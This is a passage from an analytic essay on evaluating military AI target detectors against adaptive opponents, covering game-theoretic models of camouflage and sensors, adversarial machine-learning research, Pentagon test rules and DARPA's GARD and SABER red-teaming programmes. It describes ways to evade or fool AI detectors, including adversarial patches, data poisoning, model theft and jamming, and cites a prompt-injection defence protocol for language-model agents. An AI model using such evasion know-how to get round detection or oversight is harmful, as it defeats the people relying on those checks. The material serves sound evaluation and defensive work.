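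A truck crew also gets worse feedback than the attackers in these studies. In some of Nasr and colleagues' settings, the attacker can see the model's scores or even its internal calculations. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) studies a harder case, where the attacker sees only the system's decisions and the defence can adapt. A crew can't reliably see even the decisions, since a safe trip may only mean that no drone passed. The crew must also experiment in the open, where the other side can photograph each new pattern and start retraining its model.

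The consequences of failure also differ. An attacker who fails against a language model can usually try again, but a truck crew that fails may lose the truck. A paint scheme with a 90 percent success rate in the laboratory would therefore be much less impressive on a supply road. Even if it still worked in 90 percent of encounters, a truck that met five drones on a trip would get through all five only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), assuming the encounters were independent.

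Because of these differences, results such as "over 90 percent" don't predict how often or how soon camouflage will defeat a drone. In one setting of the 2026 web-agent study, the attacker prepares against one model and then faces another without any queries. This resembles the battlefield more closely, since a crew can practise on a commercial detector but not on the one in the drone.

Laboratory attackers are in some respects weaker than real ones. Many image studies allow only small changes to the pixels, so that a human would still give the image the same label, and a Go opponent has to obey the rules. An army can put a truck in a barn, drive at night, send decoys first or jam the drone's link to its operator. The Marines had spent six days in front of the detector and could use whatever was lying around, so they didn't need its scores or a long series of attempts to evade it.

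## Treating hiding and finding as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on someone else's decisions, is one way to estimate the error after a reply, *R*, which a fixed test can't measure. A modeller lists each side's possible actions, estimates the result of each pair of actions, and works out which reply would do a given system the most damage.

### Two sensors and three kinds of truck

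Suppose a drone unit can fit each drone with a visual or a thermal sensor. A truck crew can leave its truck as it is, paint it or shield its heat. The table gives invented hit rates.

| Sensor | No countermeasure | Paint | Heat shielding | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 90% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Thermal | 80% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

On unaltered trucks, the visual sensor has a hit rate of 90 percent and the thermal sensor 80 percent. If the testers add equal numbers of painted and shielded trucks, the visual sensor still does better, averaging 63 percent against 60. But crews who face only visual sensors will paint every truck, and the hit rate will drop to 20 percent. If the unit uses only thermal sensors, the crews will shield their trucks instead, and the rate will be 30 percent.

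The unit can do better by using both. Let *v* be the share of drones with a visual sensor, and suppose the unit assigns the sensors at random, so that a crew can't tell which one is coming. The hit rates in percent are

no countermeasure: 90v + 80(1 − v) = 80 + 10v

paint: 20v + 70(1 − v) = 70 − 50v

heat shielding: 80v + 30(1 − v) = 30 + 50v

Increasing *v* raises the hit rate against shielded trucks and lowers it against painted ones. The lower of the two rates is highest when they are equal, at 70 − 50*v* = 30 + 50*v*, which gives *v* = 0.4. With 40 percent visual and 60 percent thermal sensors, the unit hits 50 percent of painted trucks, 50 percent of shielded trucks and 84 percent of unaltered ones. It therefore hits at least 50 percent whichever option in the table the crews choose.

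No other plan guarantees the unit more. If the crews paint a share *q* of the trucks and shield the rest, visual sensors hit 80 − 60*q* percent and thermal sensors hit 30 + 40*q* percent. At *q* = 0.5 both hit 50 percent, so the unit can't beat 50 percent with any choice of sensors.

A system's exploitability is the best result any system can guarantee minus the result this one gets against the opponent's best reply. It is 30 points for the visual sensor (50 − 20), 20 for the thermal sensor and zero for the mixture. Compared with the visual sensor, the mixture hits fewer unaltered trucks (84 percent instead of 90) but more trucks whose crews respond (50 percent instead of 20).

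### Who moves first

The hit rate of 50 percent holds when neither side knows the other's choice in a particular encounter. Game theorists call this simultaneous play, though the two sides may choose at different times. Even if the crews know the 40:60 split, no choice of countermeasure can push the hit rate below 50 percent as long as they don't know which sensor the next drone carries. If each batch of drones carried only one kind of sensor, crews could examine a wreck, choose the matching countermeasure, and cut the average hit rate to 26 percent (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30).

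| Who sees what | Best choices | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| The crew sees the sensor before choosing | The unit uses thermal; the crew shields | 30% |
| Neither side sees the other's choice | Both sides mix | 50% |
| The unit sees the truck before choosing | The crew paints; the unit uses thermal | 70% |

In this example, the unit gains 20 points by hiding the choice of sensor, and another 20 if a scout reports the truck's paint before the strike drone takes off.

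*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) treats a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower sees it and responds, as the natural model of spam filtering. An email provider puts a filter into service, and spammers can test messages on it before they send the rest. According to the paper, the provider can safely use the solution of the simultaneous game, in which neither side sees the other's choice first, only if the spammers act rationally and know nothing about the filter, and the game has only one equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Spammers who can test the filter don't meet these conditions, because they can learn about it.

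A fielded detector usually resembles the spam filter. Every drone with the same software uses the same weights, so there is no random draw to conceal, and the weights stay fixed for weeks while the crews experiment.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old email and tested them on later email from four collections. Their best Stackelberg filter, which assumes that one side moves first, beat a standard filter in 69 statistical comparisons and lost in six. Against a filter that assumes both sides move at once, it won 16 comparisons and lost 14. Taking the opponent into account therefore mattered much more than the order of play. In the collection that covered only a few months, most filters did about equally well. But spammers had written all the test email without encountering these filters, so the test measures how well each filter worked on later email, not how spammers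 would have adapted to it.

### Replies that go round in circles

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues had earlier computed how each side should best reply to the other in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They list camouflage against aerial surveillance among their examples of arms races, but their experiments used spam. A standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer could respond optimally by adding up to 20 harmless words to each message, the filter missed all 481, while a filter that anticipated the added words missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 and the filter that anticipated the spammer's changes missed 164.

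The recovery from 481 to 93 is close to a best case, because each side knew the other's costs and the spammer still assumed it faced the old filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows a classifier perfectly, and studied how much an attacker can learn by probing it.

The anticipating filter also blocked no honest messages, while the standard one blocked two. It modeled spammers as disguising their messages, so it treated a slightly suspicious message with no disguise as probably honest. By the same logic, a detector could treat an unpainted truck as probably civilian, but this would work only while nearly all army trucks were painted.

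When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the results kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added words typical of honest email, and the retrained filter began treating them as signs of spam. After the spammer dropped these words, they stopped counting as signs of spam, and the spammer started using them again.

The sensor game also cycles if each side responds only to the other's latest move. Crews paint their trucks against visual sensors, which lowers the hit rate to 20 percent, and the unit switches to thermal, which raises it to 70. The crews then switch to shielding, which lowers it to 30, and the unit returns to visual, which raises it to 80 and gives the crews a reason to paint again. If the unit needs six weeks for each change and the crews need two, the average hit rate is 37.5 percent. The mixture's hit rate is 50 percent however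 fast the crews adapt.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. Its examples are civilian, such as a bank that predicts a high risk of default and charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper defines performative risk, the same quantity as *R*, as a model's average loss on the data that its use produces. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on that data gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

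Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to settle if any of their conditions is missing. In the sensor game, a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data. Crews do best to shield every truck when 39 percent of the sensors are visual, but to paint every truck when 41 percent are. Real crews differ in what they know and which materials they have, so they would switch more gradually, which should make retraining steadier.

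A stable model is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that a developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced. To confirm that it is optimal, the developer would have to compare it with every possible alternative, each on the data that alternative would have produced.

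### Countermeasures that cost something

So far the crews have cared only about being hit. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) adds the cost of the disguise. In its example, a school finds that children from homes with many books do well, so it uses the number of books in admissions. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with unread books, but they will do so only if a place at the school is worth more to them than the books cost. Suppose no family will buy more than 20 books. A school that wants homes with at least 50 can then ask for 70, and families who start with 49 won't reach it. The strategic maximum is the paper's term for the best accuracy a classifier can achieve after people respond this way.

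The drawbacks of a hiding method also change the sensor game. Suppose heat shielding takes up so much of a truck's load that the crew considers it as bad as 20 extra points of risk. If the unit uses 25 percent visual sensors, the crew compares a risk of 57.5 for paint with 62.5 for shielding (42.5 + 20). It chooses paint, and the unit hits 57.5 percent, more than the 50 percent it could guarantee without knowing how the crew weighs the lost capacity. But if the crew considers the lost capacity only as bad as 10 points, the total for shielding is 52.5, so the crew chooses shielding and the hit rate drops to 42.5 percent. Planning around an opponent's preferences can therefore do worse than the cautious mixture if the unit misjudges them.

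The unit could draw the wrong conclusion from its own records. While every truck is painted, thermal sensors have a hit rate of 70 percent and visual sensors 20 percent, so an analyst would probably recommend removing the visual sensors. But the crews avoided shielding because of those sensors. Without them, the crews would switch to shielding, and the hit rate would fall to 30 percent.

Hardt and colleagues tested how much a wrong cost estimate matters, using 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They deliberately trained their classifier with a distorted version of the spammers' costs. It still beat a standard classifier when the simulated spammers changed their reviews only a little. An army would probably misjudge an enemy's costs more badly than this. In this test too, a computer worked out the spammers' responses.

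Finding the best classifier can also take too long. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general cost functions even a close approximation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve.

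### Searching for the best reply

A game with two sensors and three kinds of truck can be solved by hand. But a crew that can combine ten colours, five nets, 20 parking places and 24 departure times has 24,000 options, too many to test individually. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the double-oracle method for such cases. It applied the method to a robot that has to cross a building without being seen by sensors in unknown positions.

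The method starts with one action for each side and solves that tiny game. It then searches all of each side's allowed actions for the best reply to the other side's current strategy, adds these replies to the game, and solves it again. It stops when neither search finds an improvement. An "oracle" is any procedure that finds a best reply, such as a route planner for the robot.

The sensor game takes four rounds. The two right-hand columns give the hit rate after each side's best reply to the current solution.

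| Round | Sensors in the game | Truck options in the game | Solution | After the crew's best reply | After the unit's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visual | None | Visual against unaltered trucks | 20% (paint) | 90% (visual) |
| 2 | Visual | None, paint | Visual against paint | 20% (paint) | 70% (thermal) |
| 3 | Visual, thermal | None, paint | Thermal against paint | 30% (shielding) | 70% (thermal) |
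| 4 | Visual, thermal | None, paint, shielding | Both mixtures | 50% | 50% |

The best guaranteed hit rate always lies between the two figures on the right. After round 3 it must be between 30 and 70 percent, so a tester knows before solving the game that the thermal sensor's exploitability is at most 40 points. The first rounds resemble the countermeasure cycle, with paint followed by thermal sensors and then shielding. But because the method keeps the earlier actions in the game, it arrives at the mixture instead of going back to visual sensors alone.

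In one of McMahan and colleagues' tests, the opponent could place a sensor in 92 ways. Solving the whole game directly took 8,713 seconds, while the double-oracle method took 18 seconds and 30 rounds. The method is fast because most actions, such as a long detour, are never a best reply, so it never adds them to the game it solves. If it has to add nearly every action, it is slower than solving the whole game directly.

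A search can find combinations that nobody thought to put on a fixed list, such as a cheap net beside a particular wall at dawn, even if the net, the wall and the hour each do little alone. It can only combine the options it is given. The tester also needs a hit rate for each combination the search tries, from a simulation or new trials, and an error in the simulation can make an ineffective combination look like a good countermeasure.

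A poor search can make a system look much safer than it is. If the search for the crew's reply overlooked shielding in round 3, the method would stop there and report a guaranteed hit rate of 70 percent, when the true figure is 30. The weak adaptive attacks described in the previous section mislead developers in the same way. For a game where several sensors search for a moving hider over many steps, Halvorson, Conitzer and Parr (2009) used an approximate search with a proven limit on its error, because an exact best reply for the searchers took too long to compute. If a search for the crew's reply always comes within five points of the best one, a reported guarantee of 70 percent means the true figure is at least 65.

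### Hiders and finders in air warfare

Military scholars describe a similar contest without payoff tables. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "hider-finder competition" for the sequence of innovations, countermeasures and counter-innovations in an age of advanced sensors. The idea comes from a study of submarine warfare. In this account, each side hides and searches at the same time, so an air defence radar risks being found whenever it transmits. The sensor game leaves out this risk because its drones lose nothing by searching.

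Calcara and colleagues examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that large drones had not overturned air warfare, and that electronic warfare, air defences and skilled personnel still mattered a great deal. In a game model, these factors change the hit rates. If an expert crew using a thermal sensor hits 70 percent of painted trucks, a new crew may hit far fewer, so a table of hit rates measured with one unit may be wrong for another.

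Their study is about large drones, and cheap ones may be different. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have changed war through their numbers. Numbers also matter in the sensor game. If the unit sends one visual and one thermal drone at every truck, and their misses are independent, at least one drone hits 76 percent of painted trucks (1 − 0.8 × 0.3) and 86 percent of shielded ones (1 − 0.2 × 0.7). The guaranteed hit rate rises from 50 to 76 percent with the same sensors, but the unit needs twice as many drones.

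### When the table is wrong

The hit rates in a real table would be estimates. If thermal drones hit 9 of 30 shielded trucks in trials, the estimated hit rate is 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Since 60 percent of the drones in the mixture are thermal, the mixture's guaranteed hit rate could be about 10 points lower than calculated. In general, if no figure in the table is too high by more than *d* points, the calculated guarantee is too high by at most *d* points.

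Irrational opponents are less of a problem. Dalvi and colleagues call the assumption that opponents play optimally highly unrealistic, and say that standard game theory gives no guidance when they don't. This objection is serious when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, as in the example with the cost of shielding. But in the original sensor game, a crew that chooses badly only raises the hit rate above 50 percent, so the unit keeps its guarantee, though it may miss a chance to exploit the crew's mistake.

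The theory of performative prediction also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when it is used. But opponents in a war keep their earlier adaptations. A transport unit that has bought heat shields, for example, still has them when the thermal drones return.

The largest errors come from actions missing from the table. Suppose the testers tried paint and shielding separately, and a crew then uses both on one truck. If visual sensors hit this truck 20 percent of the time and thermal sensors 30 percent, the 40:60 mixture hits 26 percent, barely half the rate it was supposed to guarantee. Thermal sensors alone now do better than the mixture, reversing the ranking of the two plans.

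New options for the crews can't raise what the unit can guarantee, so 50 percent remains an upper limit for these two sensors with one drone per truck, and the visual sensor still can't guarantee more than 20 percent. The mixture still guarantees 50 percent against trucks that use a listed option, so if a tenth of the trucks have a disguise that no drone can beat, the unit still hits at least 45 percent overall.

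The unit can also add the new disguise to the table and solve the game again. In this case, the solution is to use only thermal sensors and hit 30 percent. But the table doesn't show how long the unit will need to notice the disguise and measure each sensor against it. Dalvi and colleagues expected that classifiers facing an opponent would always need regular human intervention, because opponents are resourceful and unpredictable. For example, a table drawn up before DARPA's Squad X test probably wouldn't have included a cardboard box as a disguise.

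## How armed forces test AI-enabled systems now

DARPA learned about the cardboard box because its testers let the Marines try whatever they liked. Official test programmes rarely give an opponent that much freedom, and most of their rules deal with other problems.

An armed force can learn about a new weapon at three stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specification, for example whether the drone from the first section finds 80 percent of uncovered trucks at 500 metres. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in realistic conditions, with poor weather, a weak radio link and colleagues playing the enemy. The last stage is combat, where the real enemy shapes the conditions and units report what worked.

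The US Air Force has decades of practice in the first two stages, but mostly with aircraft and bombs. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously. According to Federal News Network, the study described these difficulties as common to other federal agencies.

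### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains the main American rules for operational testing of AI-enabled weapons. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model, such as a truck detector, learns from labelled examples. It leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

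The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second, and they share the third with the testers so that both measure the same thing. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves, so a developer can't try 20 versions on its images and report the one with the luckiest score. This set must not contain any example from the other three, and it must include some cases unlike the training data.

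But the independent set is still a fixed test set. Testers build it from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning, and add to it over time. They can add photographs of a striped truck only after someone has thought of putting stripes on one.

The manual covers opponents mainly in its rules for live-fire tests, which measure how well a weapon survives attack and how much damage it does. These tests must include techniques for defeating AI, among them data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), interrogation, evasion and extraction. The manual defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, which is broad enough to cover both striped paint and a cardboard box. It defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which isn't an attack. The drafters presumably meant stealing a model or its secrets. For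 tests of a model on its own, outside the weapon, the manual lists attacks only among the things that testing "may include".

None of these rules requires an opponent who sees the result of one round and picks a new countermeasure for the next. Testers could comply by running a list of attacks written in advance, which would estimate the worst error over stated changes, *W*, rather than the error after a reply, *R*. The manual doesn't forbid an opponent who adapts, so whether a test includes one depends largely on how ambitious the test team is.

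### Retesting after an update

The Department of Defense manual calls for testing to continue after a weapon enters service. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain the model, and which tests they must then repeat. Testers must help detect data drift, a gradual change in the data the sensors collect, and support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one does not work properly. The manual also notes that a rapidly changing threat may invalidate earlier results.

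However, it sets no general deadline or threshold. Each programme's manager writes the criteria that trigger a new operational test. A manager under pressure to deliver could set them so high that a retrained detector never has to be retested.

Retesting everything would also be slow. Suppose an update has lowered a drone's hit rate from 70 to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers need about 350 attacks with each version, which would take five weeks at 20 attacks a day. The developers may have issued another version by then. Replaying recorded video through both versions is much quicker, and the manual tells testers to automate as much as they can, but a replay can't show how crews would change their nets in response to the new version.

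For developmental testing, the Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and finished a second guidebook, for autonomous systems, that September (Department of Defense, 2025). Both guidebooks are advisory, unlike the manual, which programmes must follow.

### What was in force in 2026

The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still listed the manual as current and unchanged in July 2026. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The manual may change soon, because the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, announced in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals.

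The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones. It would therefore probably cover a drone with terminal guidance, but not a fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim, quoted by Senator Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of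 any revision that compressed testing. Gallego described the existing directive as requiring weapons to be suitably robust to adversarial manipulation, the requirement most relevant to paint and decoys.

Congress has been moving the other way. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists an enacted provision on giving notice when the directive is waived. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind each target selection. These records could show whether an attack failed because of the detector, the lock or the radio link, which the public evidence from Ukraine almost never shows.

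### Cuts to the test office

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) issued the manual and also reviews the test plans of weapons on its oversight list. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth expected the cut to save $300 million a year and said redundant work was slowing weapons delivery.

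The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Sources differ on the starting number of posts. Breaking Defense gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, but the rows of GAO's table add up to 89. The last row below divides the number of programmes on the oversight list by the number of posts in the office's specialist areas, such as air and naval warfare.

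| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts in GAO's table | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Posts in specialist areas | 72 | 22 | 37 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Programmes per specialist post | 3.7 | 7.9 | 4.7 |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 of the posts it had lost, which neither Breaking Defense nor Senator Warren's letter mentions. The workload fell from 7.9 programmes per specialist post to 4.7, but it would have fallen only to 7.2 if the office had kept its earlier list of 265 programmes. The office removed some programmes because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

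Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. This was the judgment of employees whose workload had grown, though they were also the people best placed to notice the risk. Senator Warren's letter incorrectly presents it as GAO's own finding. One gap in expertise was in electronic warfare, the field with the best-documented countermeasures in Ukraine. The office also had trouble accessing test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract.

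The office is especially likely to miss cheap drones. Rapid programmes often use a shortened route called the middle tier of acquisition, and in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route were on the oversight list. Staff worried that the services could choose it to avoid operational and live-fire testing.

It has also become harder for outsiders to follow the results. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that then published copies. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure, but on 17 August the files were still on its website for anyone who knew the addresses.

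### GARD and SABER

DARPA has funded research on the opponent that the manual leaves undefined. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began around 2020, aimed to develop a theory of why models can be fooled, build defences that work against many kinds of attack, and create a way to test those defences.

The most lasting products were tools. Armory, a software testbed, runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence under repeatable conditions, and the attacker can have full knowledge of the defence. The APRICOT dataset contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, each designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. A patch that works in a photograph has survived printing, odd angles and changing light, which many purely digital attacks have not. But APRICOT is a fixed test set, because its photographs stay the same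 when defences change. Armory is more useful for testing defences against an adaptive opponent, provided somebody keeps writing new attacks for it.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a later DARPA programme, moves from software to vehicles. It aims to build a red team, a group assigned to act as the opponent, that can assess AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in operational exercises. Its methods include poisoned training data, physical patches and theft of models, combined with cyberattacks and electronic warfare. The combination matters because a real opponent can jam a drone's link and disguise a truck with paint on the same day, and testing either attack alone might reveal no weakness. Detailed results for a weapon in service will probably stay secret, since an enemy could use them to learn which attacks work.

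### Drone competitions and tests at the front

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme buys cheap attack drones through a series of trials. It invited 25 companies to the first, called the Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia in February 2026. Military operators flew the drones instead of company pilots, so the results are a better guide to ordinary use than a manufacturer's demonstration. The Pentagon plans to buy more drones from fewer companies in later rounds.

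In a drone competition, a company can improve its drone between rounds, but no opponent has an incentive to defeat it. The organisers can put jammers or decoys on the course, but they also need comparable scores, so they have good reason not to change the jamming partway through when one drone does well. The competition can therefore rank drones against a given level of jamming, but it doesn't show how long the winner's advantage would last.

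Weapons tested in Ukraine face the enemy's own countermeasures. In July 2025 the Ukrainian initiative Brave1 launched Test in Ukraine, a scheme in which foreign companies send weapons and train Ukrainian crews remotely. The crews try the weapons in combat conditions and report back. Ukrainian units also test weapons they have modified themselves, as the Azov corps did with its longer-range Hornets.

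Russian forces jam, hide and set out decoys as they choose, and they can change all of it overnight. No test range gives an opponent as much freedom. But testing in combat gives a crew less control, because it can't ask the Russians to repeat yesterday's jamming so that it can compare two versions of a detector. The crew also doesn't learn about the trucks that both the drone and its operator missed.

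| Test | Realism | Opponent's freedom | Repetition | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's independent test set | Real or synthetic data | None during the test | Easy; the set grows | Testers withhold the data |
| Pentagon's live-fire tests | Real equipment | Testers choose the attacks | Each programme sets its own triggers | Summaries in annual reports |
| DARPA's Squad X trial | Real people at a simple site | Almost unlimited | One day with eight Marines | One official's account |
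| GARD | Mostly digital, with some photographs | Attackers can study the defence | Anyone can rerun it | Open tools and data |
| SABER | Vehicles in exercises | A red team can combine attacks | Several exercises planned | Aims and methods |
| Drone Dominance | Real drones and military operators | Organisers set the course | Successive rounds | Mainly results by company |
| Ukrainian front-line tests | Combat | Unlimited | Constant, but never under the same conditions | Selected videos and statements |

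The tests that give opponents the most freedom are the hardest to repeat. GARD comes closest to combining that freedom with repeatability, but its tests run mostly on computers, where opponents don't have to carry out their attacks with real vehicles.

Britain puts more weight on approval before use. While units wait for regulators to clear small armed drones, they can hardly begin to learn from their mistakes in using them.

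### Speed and independence

The argument for fielding weapons quickly is that opponents develop countermeasures quickly. If a new navigation system works at its best for about two weeks, a three-month test will finish after the enemy has learned to counter it. Combat also reveals countermeasures that no tester would have imagined. Even DOT&E concedes that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". Hegseth has applied the same reasoning to defences against drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons.

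Those who want independent tests to come first reply that people reporting from the front often have something to sell or defend. A manufacturer can publicize ten successful strikes and leave out thirty misses. After the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quoted former officials who thought weapons might arrive sooner but without a critical independent check. Other former officials, quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), were less worried and said the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer but safety might not. The individual services still carry out the tests themselves.

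How much testing a weapon needs before use depends partly on which mistakes an army can tolerate and learn from in combat. If a Hornet misses a striped truck, Ukraine loses one cheap drone and gains an image for retraining. If a detector mistakes a farm tractor for an army truck, the strike may kill somebody, and it destroys much of the evidence of the error. Combat is therefore a reasonable source of feedback on missed targets, but a very bad way to learn about false engagements. Testers can measure false alarms on civilian vehicles beforehand, without an enemy, and the result should remain more reliable than a hit rate because civilians aren't trying to fool the detector. They would need to repeat the measurement after retraining the model.

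Independent testing doesn't have to be slow, either. GAO found in a December 2025 audit that the policies covering most American weapons spending largely left out practices such as involving testers early. It wanted iterative testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations but had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

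The test office now wants to reduce or eliminate the separation between company, developmental and operational tests. That would save time, but testers who help shape a weapon may judge it less harshly, and developers who work with them may learn what the final test contains. Amy Henninger, who became the office's director in March 2026, had told senators that she would press for "speed and automation everywhere", though not at the expense of live testing, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025).

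The case for learning in combat is also much stronger for Ukraine than for the United States, because Ukrainian units face Russian countermeasures every day whether or not anybody has tested their drones. An American unit in peacetime has no such opponent, and the lessons it borrows from Ukraine come from Russian jammers, Ukrainian crews and last season's camouflage. It will not face an opponent who fights back until it is at war unless its testers provide one.

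## Designing a test against an opponent who adapts

Testers can create an opponent who adapts by giving a red team time, freedom and a reason to win. SABER, DARPA's red-teaming programme for AI-enabled vehicles, has the most detailed public plan for doing so. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, by the programme's manager (Bastian, 2025), describes two nine-month exercises, one against a ground vehicle and one against a drone. The red team attacks at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and its last attack is meant to be 40 percent more effective than its first.

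That plan measures how much the red team improves. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), improving the vehicles is outside the programme's scope, although their owners will receive feedback. SABER therefore won't show how quickly an owner can repair a system or how long the repair lasts.

The following protocol adds those parts. No published proposal seems to contain all of it. Steps from published proposals are labeled with the proposal's name, and the other steps and all the numerical limits are suggestions.

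1. The owner and the testers agree on the mission, the forbidden errors, what counts as a defeat, and what they will do about each possible result.
2. The testers decide what the red team knows, what it may observe and what it may spend.
3. The red team attacks, and changes its tactics until it succeeds or runs out of time.
4. The owner repairs the system, and the testers repeat all the earlier attacks and the checks on civilian vehicles.
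5. The red team attacks the repaired version, and the owner repairs it again.
6. A fresh red team, which the owner has never met, attacks the final version.

### The mission and the forbidden errors

A hypothetical drone patrols a supply road with a detector that prompts an operator when it finds an army truck, and the operator approves or rejects the strike. In the test, the drone carries no warhead, and its recordings show what it would have hit. The owner wants to hit army trucks, and the red team wants to get them through. Bastian pairs the goals in the same way in the ground exercise, where the owner wants the vehicle to drive faster on its own and the red team wants to slow it down.

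The main forbidden error is a false engagement. It needs its own limit, because a combined score would let a high hit rate make up for strikes on farm tractors. A hazard analysis can reveal other forbidden errors. For each action, such as approving a strike, engineers ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or continued for too long. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes such an analysis for a drone flown by a neural network. The drone had already passed the mandatory safety reviews, but the analysts found 50 more safety-critical issues, and some procedures for handing control between human and software were ambiguous.

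The definition of defeat has to allow for luck. Suppose the drone normally misses 20 percent of army trucks, and the red team wins if at least five trucks in a batch of ten get through. Without any countermeasure, the red team would win about 3 percent of batches. If it sent one batch a day for 14 days, it would have a 37 percent chance of at least one lucky win. If a win counted only when the red team repeated it with ten more trucks, that chance would fall below 2 percent.

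People tend to explain away bad results, so the owner should write down before the test what each result would mean. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a protocol for testing the defences of language-model agents, states in advance what both success and failure would mean. The measures may need revision as the mission changes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises programme offices to keep discussing them with testers and operators, because technical scores may not match performance in use.

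### What the red team knows, sees and spends

SABER will test four levels of attacker access, which DARPA calls white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. In a white-box test the attacker can usually read the model's weights, and in a black-box test it can only try inputs and see outputs. DARPA doesn't define "hidden-box", which presumably means the attacker can't query the system at all. A truck crew is normally in that position, but it moves closer to white-box access if its army recovers a working drone.

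Testing the detector against red teams with and without access to the model shows how much its robustness depends on secrecy. If red teams need two weeks to evade it without the model and one day with it, the owner should spend money on encrypting the software and expect opponents to evade the detector soon after they first capture an intact copy.

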